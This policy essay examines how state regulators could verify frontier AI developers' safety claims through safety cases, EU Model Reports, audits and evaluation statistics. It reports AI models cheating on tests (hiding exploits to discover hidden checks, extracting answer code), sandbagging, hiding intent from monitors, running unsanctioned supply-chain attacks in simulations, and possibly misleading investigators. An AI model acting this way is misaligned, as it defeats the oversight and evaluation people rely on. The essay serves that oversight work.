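A safety case that relies on reading a model's reasoning assumes that no grader penalised the model during training for writing that it intended to cheat. The rule about graders protects that assumption. Monitors often catch a model cheating because it writes down its intention, and if a grader penalised that text, the model might learn to leave it out and cheat anyway. The developer's training records can show whether any grader did this.

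These guidelines cover only training, while the summaries cover internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) goes further, listing safety cases among the processes the company has introduced. The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may then review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. All of these reviewers belong to OpenAI. A state office that asked for the safety case would be requesting a document the company says it now produces for itself.

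The quality of the documents is a separate question. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure that the September guidelines would be enough, but thought them "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully implemented them. An outside reader is desirable because OpenAI might not do so.

### The European Model Report

European officials already receive something close to a safety case. Companies that sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promise to send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. Signing is voluntary, but the Code helps companies meet mandatory duties under the EU's AI Act.

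In the Model Report, the developer has to justify its view that the model's risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would stop holding. It must also give all evaluation results relevant to those risks. For each evaluation it explains:

- how it ran the test and what tasks the test contained;
- how it scored the answers;
- how it tried to draw out the model's full ability, which people in the field call elicitation;
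- how the scores compare with those of humans, where that applies, and of other versions of the model.

The Code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, which can be trajectories, from each relevant evaluation. If a trajectory materially shaped the developer's understanding of a risk, the developer must include it too, and the AI Office can ask for more samples later. Five samples are far too few to estimate a success rate, but they let a reader see what the tasks looked like and whether the grading made sense. Random selection also keeps the developer from sending its five most reassuring runs, provided the selection really was random.

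A state could copy most of this. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies thought a summary every three months was excessive, yet companies that signed the Code have accepted a much more demanding requirement in Europe. Lehane wanted signing the Code to count as compliance with California law. The office could instead accept the Model Report, so that the developer wouldn't have to write a second document and officials would get the evidence.

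States need information about models that companies use only in-house, but these models may never have a Model Report, because the duty to send one begins when a model goes on sale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, has a similar limit. Its risk process covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internal models that might circumvent oversight only "in some cases". An official reading a summary based on this framework would want to know which cases those are. The Code is a good template for the contents of a submission, but the states would need a different trigger, such as the first day staff use a model for ordinary work.

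The AI Office can also demand access to a model, which gives its written questions more force than a state's would have. The reports are confidential, so there is little public evidence of how much its staff have learned from them.

### How a submission would work

A state could combine the European contents with the structure of a safety case in the following way.

1. The developer sends its summary through the office's confidential channel, as it does now, and numbers each conclusion.
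2. It attaches an index that links every numbered conclusion to the artefacts behind it. The index names and describes the artefacts without reproducing them, so a summary with eight conclusions might need an index of eight pages.
3. It includes a first tranche of records that would be of little use to a thief: evaluation results, the conditions of each test, and a few random samples with hazardous details removed.
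4. The office reads these, picks one or two conclusions, and asks for more. It might want the full grading rules, or 30 trajectories that it has selected by number. The developer sends them, opens a reading room, or explains in writing why it can't do either.
5. The office writes a short finding on each conclusion it examined. The records may support the conclusion, support a narrower one, fail to support it, or leave the matter open. The developer gets a chance to reply, and the office refers a suspected false statement to the attorney general where the law allows.

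Because the office chooses what to examine after the developer has filed, the developer has to prepare every entry as if somebody will read it. Unalterable storage, which OpenAI recommends, would also let the office be more confident that the trajectories it receives in the fourth step are the ones that existed in the first.

A finding should also list what the office didn't examine. Otherwise a developer could later claim that the office had approved six conclusions it never examined, which is what worries people who would rather the office held no records at all.

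New York's office could probably adopt such a procedure under its rulemaking power. Cal OES would most likely need a new law or developers willing to cooperate.

### A specimen entry

In its November post, OpenAI says it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. A company making that claim in a summary might support it with the entry below, in which everything except the claim is invented.

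| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The company monitors every internal deployment in which a frontier model uses tools |
| Models and period | All frontier models that staff used between July and September |
| Argument | A model needs tools to affect other systems, so monitoring these deployments covers the ways it could cause harm directly |
| Artefact A | List of internal deployments and the tools available in each; sent with the summary |
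| Artefact B | Total sessions and monitored sessions for each deployment; sent with the summary |
| Artefact C | Alerts, staff reviews and their outcomes; encrypted copy on request |
| Artefact D | Results of a test in which staff planted misbehaviour for the monitors to find; on request |
| Assumptions | List A is complete; the model's reasoning and actions reveal misbehaviour clearly enough for a monitor to notice |
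| Contrary evidence | Two deployments ran without monitoring for nine days in August |
| What would change the conclusion | Discovery of a deployment missing from list A; a fall in the planted-misbehaviour detection rate below the company's own threshold |

An official can test the claim with the first two artefacts and no knowledge of machine learning. If list A has 41 deployments that use tools and artefact B has figures for only 39, the records don't support the claim. The official would then ask about the two deployments without figures.

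The entry also shows how limited the claim is. Artefacts A and B can establish that monitoring was switched on, but only C and D provide evidence about whether it would catch anything. Someone reading the claim in a summary could easily miss this difference.

Developers would probably like the row for contrary evidence least. A company may get away with leaving an awkward fact out of a free-form summary, but if it knows about the nine days and writes "none" in this row, it has made a false statement. The attorney general would then only have to show that the statement was material.

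### Whether this just produces paperwork

*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, warns that reporting under SB 53 could become "a mere administrative formality". Companies would produce data that "checks the box" without improving anyone's understanding of the real problems. An index would give them more of this data to produce. The best safety engineers might spend their time on formatting, and a company with good lawyers could look safer than one with good engineers.

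This has happened with safety cases before. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the document as a box-ticking exercise. They left about 40 percent of the hazards on their list open. The firm acting as independent adviser endorsed the work without reading the reports behind it.

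The Nimrod case is a strong warning against documents that nobody reads critically, and the warning would apply to an index too. But a reader who had asked for the list of open hazards would have seen that the work was unfinished. The follow-up request in the procedure above lets the office ask for this kind of record, but it only helps if the office uses it. A state that won't pay for a couple of engineers to read the records should not demand them, because Reason Foundation's prediction would then very likely come true.

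The format can help a little if the index is short, uses records that the developer made for its own purposes, and leaves no room for general assurances. It would also help if companies agreed on what counts as good evidence. OpenAI has called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Until such standards exist, each developer will decide for itself how much evidence is enough, and the office will have to object when it disagrees.

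Part of the objection still holds. A developer can document a weak test thoroughly, and it can fill in every row truthfully without ever running the experiment that would have raised concerns. A careful official may notice that the index contains no test of, say, whether the model can disable its own monitoring, and can ask why. But the official can't run that test or search the company's files to see whether someone else did.

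## The case for auditors and government testers with direct access

A tester with access to the model can run an experiment that is missing from the company's documents, and an auditor with access to the company's systems can find out whether someone has already run it. People who want the state to have this access complain that a company's documents cover only the questions the company thought to ask, but they mostly don't object to the use of documents.

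In the hacking test from earlier sections, the trajectories show that a longer time limit could have raised the success rate from 6 percent to as much as 46 percent, but a reader can't determine the actual increase from them. A tester could rerun the test with a limit of eight hours instead of two and have an answer within days.

Access to the company's systems could also help an auditor find deployments the company left out of its reports. In the specimen entry on monitoring, an official could check whether monitoring covered every internal deployment on the company's list. But if a deployment is missing from the list, it is probably missing from everything else the office receives. An auditor inside the company could compare the list with the logs of the servers that run the model, or ask the engineers.

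A low test score can also be misleading. A model may do badly because the testers didn't draw out its full ability, or because it recognised the test and held back, which people in the field call sandbagging. A model that can't do the task would get the same low score, so someone has to work with the model directly to find out which explanation is right.

In 2024 Anthropic thought the science was too new for detailed rules, but it now wants such testing to be compulsory. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a June 2026 essay in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI models to aircraft. He proposed that qualified third parties test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could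 block the release of a model that failed.

### What each level of access can establish

"Access" can mean anything from a week of typing questions into a model to months of examining its internal workings. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels, each of which combines access to the model, information about it, and time.

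| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | What an evaluator can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions and read the answers and reasoning text; use versions without safety training; switch off safety filters | The model's standing instructions and tools, its safeguards, brief statements about the company's own tests; at least 20 working days | Obvious dangerous abilities and weaknesses |
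| AL2, "grey-box" | Also retrain the model on the evaluator's own data and see how likely it was to choose each word | Detailed descriptions of the company's test methods; at least 20 working days | A more reliable upper limit on what the model can do; how well safeguards survive a targeted attack |
| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and change the model's internal calculations | Full internal test reports and transcripts, details of the training data; more than 20 working days | Hidden abilities that questions alone would miss; whether the company's reported results match its records |

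The second level matters because evaluators can easily miss a rare dangerous answer. If a model gives one once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who can ask the question only 50 times has about a 5 percent chance of seeing it even once. Staff who use the model thousands of times a day would see it regularly. An evaluator who can read the probability of each word can estimate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear. This works best for short answers. For a hacking run that lasts hours, evaluators still have little alternative to repeating the run.

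Retraining helps evaluators detect sandbagging. If a model fails a set of chemistry questions but answers most of them correctly after brief training on a few examples, the chemistry knowledge was probably already in the model. The evaluator has to choose examples that don't teach the model the answers.

The third level is more speculative. Charnock and colleagues found good results for white-box methods on models with public weights, but no case in which outside evaluators had tried them on a company's closed model. They think developers could provide AL2 today. In practice, evaluators have often had less access than AL1. For example, Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

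These levels were designed around the European Code of Practice. A state interested in internal use would need to add testing of the model as staff use it, because staff may give it more tools and permissions than customers get. An evaluator who tests only the customer version could miss the risk that the summary describes.

### Illinois' yearly audits

Illinois is the only one of the three states that will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

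The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict notes and copies. The text doesn't mention access to the model. An auditor could argue that the model is among the necessary materials, but a developer could answer that an audit of legal compliance needs only records.

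The focus on compliance is the main weakness for an office that wants to know about risk. Suppose a company promises in its framework to run a hacking test with a two-hour limit. If it runs the test exactly as promised, it has complied, even if the limit makes the result nearly worthless.

The audit could still help check the summaries. The auditor has to check compliance with the section of the Act that contains both the duty to send them and the ban on materially false statements, so a conscientious auditor would compare each summary with the internal assessment behind it. The Act doesn't explicitly mention this comparison, so the agency should tell auditors that it expects one.

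The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation and recommendations for fixing it;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
- the names of the people who did the audit, and any conflicts of interest;
- the methods they used and the nature of the information they reviewed;
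- the lead auditor's signature.

The developer receives this report first. Within 30 days it must publish a short summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. As under SB 53, it may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The agency would most want to read any passage on how a model got around its monitoring, but such a passage could easily qualify for redaction.

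Legislators seem to have expected the agency to have more than this, because they exempted any unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers it holds from public records requests. But they gave it no clear right to demand either. The agency already has to keep the summaries confidential, so there is little reason to give it only the version of the audit that the public gets.

### California's verification organizations

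On September 9, 2026, California enacted two laws on AI auditors, neither of which requires a developer to hire one. The first, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of whether a company's controls comply with state law. The agency can investigate complaints against auditors, remove them from the registry and refer them to the attorney general.

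The second, SB 813, creates the independent verification organizations, which assess a model's risks. This is harder than checking compliance. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until January 2028 to decide how organizations qualify. It must consider their technical staff, methods and independence from the companies they assess. It must also set procedures for withdrawing recognition, for example over misleading audit reports or poor cybersecurity.

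SB 813 expressly does not require developers to use these organizations. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A recognized organization must report yearly to Cal OES and the legislature on its methods and funding, but does not have to report what it found at any company.

Earlier drafts gave developers a stronger reason to volunteer for certification. One would have made certification a defence in lawsuits over harm from a model, and a later one would have created a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final text, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This is fairer to people harmed by a badly certified model.

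BSA, a software industry group, called the scheme premature because California had not yet decided which companies need audits. This worry is reasonable, since it is hard to write audit standards without knowing what the audits are for. But if California required audits first, companies would have to hire auditors before anyone had defined who was qualified.

California may now add the missing requirement. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that in September Newsom ordered agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024. In November, the Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommended compulsory independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", in the words of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading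 AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). That would include the months when only staff use a model.

Under the proposal, the state would set safety standards, and licensed verification organizations would turn them into tests. These organizations would assess models continually, with sufficient access, and give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would fix the two main faults of the Illinois audits, since the verifiers would test the model itself and the state would see all their findings. A bill would have to define "sufficient" access, perhaps as something like AL2. Otherwise, each developer would negotiate its own definition.

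None of this is binding until the legislature acts. CalMatters reports that legislators can introduce bills from December 7. It also reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly on incident reporting and the report's proposed power to shut down dangerous models, though the statement it quotes doesn't mention auditors.

### Promises to admit outside evaluators

The largest companies have promised some of this access voluntarily. In September 2026 Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months and could watch staff start to use a new model and ask about problems as they arise. Other evaluators typically receive a nearly finished model shortly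 before release.

On September 29 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. The wording is so broad that a company could satisfy it with a permanent team of testers or with a consultant who spends a week reading its policies.

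CNBC found that it was not settled who would fund the embedded evaluators, what access they would have or whom they would report to. For a state office, the reporting line matters most, because an evaluator who reports only to the company's management may well make the company safer but would leave the official reading the summary no better informed.

### Government testers

Public bodies, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already test some models before release. They don't depend on fees from developers, and they can use government expertise on weapons and hacking that private evaluators may lack. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have let both bodies probe several versions of their safety filters and have given them details of the filters' design and known weaknesses.

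Both depend on the companies' cooperation, though. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that CAISI works through "voluntary agreements" and concentrates on national security. A developer can decide which model to offer and for how long, and a state office has no right to see what the testers found. California could ask a developer for CAISI's report on a model, but the developer could refuse, and some models may have no report.

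Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can order a company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe to hand over documents and answer questions. It made its first requests in August 2026, when its enforcement powers took effect. If the answers are not enough, or it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through a programming interface or by other means, including the source code.

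A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million in California.

The Commission also has outside help in deciding when to act. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, set up in June. The panel can trigger the Commission's investigative powers by issuing an alert about a specific model, and a third of its members can ask the Commission to demand documents. A state office with two engineers might find such a panel useful, because the experts could spot problems that the engineers lack the time or background to look for.

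Like the duty to send a Model Report, these powers probably don't cover a model that a company uses only in-house. The order of the steps is still worth copying. A state office could start with the developer's records and order a test only when the records left an important question open. It might not need to order one in most quarters, but the possibility of a test would give developers a good reason to send complete records.

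### Who pays and who chooses

Private auditors sign contracts with the companies they assess, which can create a conflict of interest. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has raised this problem, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Illinois and California both ban fees that depend on the result, which stops a developer from paying more for a good report. However, the developer can still switch auditors the year after a bad report.

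Taking no fee doesn't solve this either. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies "so that they want to continue to work with us", according to CalMatters. Evaluators can't do their work without access, so a developer can apply this pressure without paying them. The same pressure could affect government testers who rely on voluntary agreements.

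METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face shows how heavily outside investigators can depend on the company they are investigating. To read more than 70,000 messages exchanged by about 1,200 OpenAI agents, METR used one of OpenAI's own models and about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, so the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them, TNW reports. To its credit, METR published these limits. But a state that wanted an inquiry on its own terms would have to pay the $400,000 itself, which is 8 percent of the $5 million yearly budget imagined earlier, before any staff costs.

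The November report suggests that California consider having state officials assign auditors to companies. A trial in Gujarat, India, offers some evidence that this could work. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In the trial, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported pollution much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much assignment alone achieved. Factory pollution is also easier to measure than a model's ability to attack a bank.

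If the state assigned auditors, it might also give a developer a team that had never tested that kind of model, or one that advises a rival. The state could let developers object to an auditor for a stated reason, while keeping the final choice.

Auditors who hope to work for a company later also have a reason to be lenient with it. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. According to CalMatters' summary, the enacted version forbids them to seek or negotiate a job there only while they are working on the audit. A longer ban would be safer, though it would also put some good people off auditing.

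Evaluators also need the company's staff to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, saying that the three broke rules on handling sensitive information and that it is committed to embedding outside assessors. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. California's whistleblower protections may not cover a conversation with a private evaluator. Any law that relies on evaluators should protect employees who speak to them.

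### Whether there are enough auditors

Few people can do this work, and the companies employ most of them. Hatheway says that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, which pays more than universities can. A few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, do most of the independent testing.

The shortage looks manageable for yearly audits, because so few developers are large enough to need one. If five companies each needed a team of ten, the audits would take 50 people. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a September letter in favour of standards for independent evaluation, so some people already work in the field. Continual testing of every model at every stage, as California's report proposes, would take far more people. The same few groups would also be working on the companies' voluntary pledges.

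Sharing audits would help. SB 813 directs the Government Operations Agency to accept, where practicable, reports an organization has already prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. A federal scheme could go further. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reports that in July six members of the US House proposed compulsory security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department.

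Accounting firms could supply more staff, and AB 1405 makes this easier by exempting licensed accountants from some of its rules. These firms already check whether companies follow their own procedures, which is much of what Illinois wants. They would need to hire specialists to judge whether a hacking test was hard enough.

More auditors won't make the tests themselves much better. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to learn much from a test about how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, said results become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of models working together. A good tester can rerun the hacking test with an eight-hour limit, but will still be unsure how the model would behave during a month of ordinary work.

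### Whether the office can still judge for itself

If a licensed verifier tells officials that a developer's assessment is sound, they have heard that conclusion from a more independent source but still can't see why it is true. If two verifiers disagreed, officials who had only the two opinions would have no good way to choose between them.

Evaluators sometimes have to take the company's word too. Charnock and colleagues note that in one evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is better than nothing, but METR could not check it without seeing those results. An office relying on an evaluator's report would need to know which parts the evaluator tested and which it accepted on trust.

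Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for federal rules offers a better approach than a simple pass or fail. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review of whether the report had enough information, careful reasoning and only appropriate redactions. The evaluator would also have to say whether it disagreed with any key claim, including the overall level of risk.

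For its own purposes, a state office could require every evaluator's report to cover:

- which models the evaluator used, with what tools and access, and for how long;
- what it asked for and did not get;
- which conclusions in the summary it examined, and which records it opened for each;
- which results it produced itself, and which it took from the company;
- any disagreement with the company or within its own team.

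The office should also be able to see the evaluator's working papers for one or two conclusions of its choice. In the hacking example, the evaluator might report that it reran the test with an eight-hour limit and the model succeeded in 19 of 50 attempts. The state's engineers could then read a few of those runs and see whether they agree with the count.

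## What evaluation results and safety test data can show

In the hacking example, raising the time limit from two hours to eight increased the successes from 3 to 19 in 50 attempts. An office that knows how a developer produced such a number can often judge how much weight to give it without access to the model.

### How an evaluation produces a number

A developer makes eight main choices between picking a model and reporting a result, and each should leave a record that the office can request. In the table, a checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training. Tokens are the chunks of text a model reads and writes, and testers use them to measure how much work it may do.

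| Choice | Record to request | Error the record could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name and date of the tested checkpoint and of those staff use | The developer tested an older or weaker version |
| Safeguards | List of filters and monitors switched on during the test | A filter that staff don't have produced the low score |
| Tasks | Task descriptions, human completion times, results for each task | The tasks were broken, unrealistic or in the training data |
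| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, time and token limits, with scores at several limits | The developer stopped before the model reached its best |
| Attempts | Planned and actual number of attempts at each task | There were too few attempts, or they ended at a convenient moment |
| Grading | Grading rules, the grader's error rate, number of runs with cheating | The grader marked correct solutions as failures |
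| Reporting | Register of every test started, including abandoned ones | The developer reported only the reassuring tests |
| Threshold | Dated document that set the threshold | The developer moved the threshold after seeing the result |

### The model version and its safeguards

Companies often keep training a model after its first safety tests. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

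AISI later received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that no model had solved that simulation before. A summary that named only "Claude Mythos Preview" could have cited either set of results, so the office needs to know which checkpoint produced them.

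Safeguards can change a result just as much. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested the model without its cyber classifiers, the automated filters meant to block hacking. The test was a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything GPT-6 Astra touched, so it could not harm a real system. In 29.2 percent of runs, it completed a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. The figure was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

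AISI switched the classifiers off to see what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The 29.2 percent therefore describes the model's behaviour, not how often an attack would get past OpenAI's protections. A company could fairly report a much lower figure with the classifiers on, provided its staff also have them on. If some employees use the model without them, for security research for example, the higher figure applies to that group, so an office should ask for both figures.

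The wording of the instructions can also affect the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in AISI's test, the model went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 runs when they ruled out the internet more explicitly.

The first of those figures is 12 percent, well below the 29.2 percent that AISI published later the same month. The two figures may be based on different runs or different actions. An official who received only one of them would not know to ask about the difference.

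### Elicitation

A low score may only reflect the testers' failure to draw out what the model can do. This is a problem for a developer that wants to report a low risk, because most of its evidence consists of tests the model failed.

AISI's tests show how much elicitation matters. AISI limits each attempt at its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, and all six on every attempt without it. On "The Last Ones", AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

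A state regulator should ask for scores at several time limits. If a model succeeds in 3 of 50 attempts whether it has two, four or eight hours, more time probably won't help it. If its successes rise from 3 to 9 to 19, the developer hasn't found the model's best performance and shouldn't claim to have.

Refusals can also hide an ability. A model trained to decline hacking requests may score zero on a hacking test without attempting the tasks. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final version and one it calls "railfree". A developer that tests only the final version should at least report how many failures were refusals.

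Letting a model try a task repeatedly is another form of elicitation. If a model succeeds in 6 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.94^20, or about 71 percent. The 71 percent figure would matter more to someone who needs to get into a network only once.

Developers can reasonably object that a test with unlimited time and specially built tools exaggerates what a model does in practice. That objection is stronger when the users are customers on a monthly plan than when they are the company's own staff, who may have far more computing power. For internal use, a generous limit is probably more realistic.

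### What a small number of attempts can show

Testers often run long tests only 10 or 20 times, so the measured success rate is a rough estimate. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the data reasonably well, calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95 percent of the time. The intervals below use Clopper–Pearson, the standard exact method.

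| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (Mythos Preview, first checkpoint) | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 (Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint) | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 3 of 50 (the hacking example) | 6% | 1% to 17% |
| 2 of 500 (Astra, explicit instructions) | 0.4% | 0.05% to 1.4% |

The first two intervals overlap heavily. Fisher's exact test, a common check for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.37 for the difference between 3 and 6 successes, so chance could easily explain it. The newer checkpoint is probably better, but the stronger evidence for that is that it completed "Cooling Tower", which the first one could not. Small differences between reports are even weaker evidence of a real difference. For example, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 2 successes in 10 for that model on "The Last Ones", and AISI later reported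 3.

A result of zero needs special care because it looks so conclusive. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of failing *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the data don't rule out:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 50 attempts, the upper bound is 5.8 percent. The bound is one-sided because only how high the rate could be matters here. A simpler approximation is 3 divided by the number of attempts. To rule out a rate above 1 percent, a developer needs about 300 straight failures, and for 0.1 percent it needs about 3,000.

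Running a test hundreds of times need not be expensive. In a median run, GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours to complete AISI's hardest simulated attack, "Zero Energy", at a cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, which any company covered by these laws can afford. Three thousand runs would cost about $500,000, so a developer might reasonably do that many only for its most serious risks.

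These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose a developer runs 10 tasks 5 times each. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again for the same reason, so the 50 attempts provide less information than 50 independent ones would. A common approximation divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of attempts per task and *r* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the 50 attempts provide about as much information as 17 independent ones. If all of them fail, the true rate across similar tasks could still be as high as about 16 percent, rather than 6 percent.

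Evaluators can fix this problem by adding tasks, but not by repeating the same ones. AISI has only six hacking tasks that take experts eight hours or longer, and lists this as one reason its estimates for long tasks are uncertain.

The office should also know how the developer decided when to stop testing. A developer could easily stop after ten runs that show nothing worrying but keep going after ten that do. AISI has released a tool called optstop that continues testing where the uncertainty is high and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough. Developers don't have to use optstop, but they should write down a similar stopping rule before the first run.

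### Grading errors and cheating

Even a respected test can be badly flawed. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and a model's solution counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic checks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

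That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark, even if every problem outside the audit is sound. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty checks lower scores and leaked problems raise them, but the two effects may not cancel out.

In a test of dangerous skills, faulty checks like these would make the model look safer than it is. A developer should therefore have people review a sample of the runs marked as failures and tell the office how many were marked wrongly.

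Cheating is a harder problem because experts disagree about how to count it. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then fits a curve to the results.

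GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it hid an exploit in an intermediate submission to discover the hidden checks. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
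|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR said it didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It instead based its conclusion that the model could not fully automate AI research on the general trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. An official who saw only "11.3 hours" would not have known how uncertain the figure was or that the conclusion relied on other evidence.

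METR's usual rule of counting cheating runs as failures makes sense for measuring programming skill, because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can write the program. But breaking into the grading system is itself a hacking skill, so a company worried about cyberattacks shouldn't record it simply as a failure. Companies should report the number of cheating runs separately and give the result with those runs counted each way.

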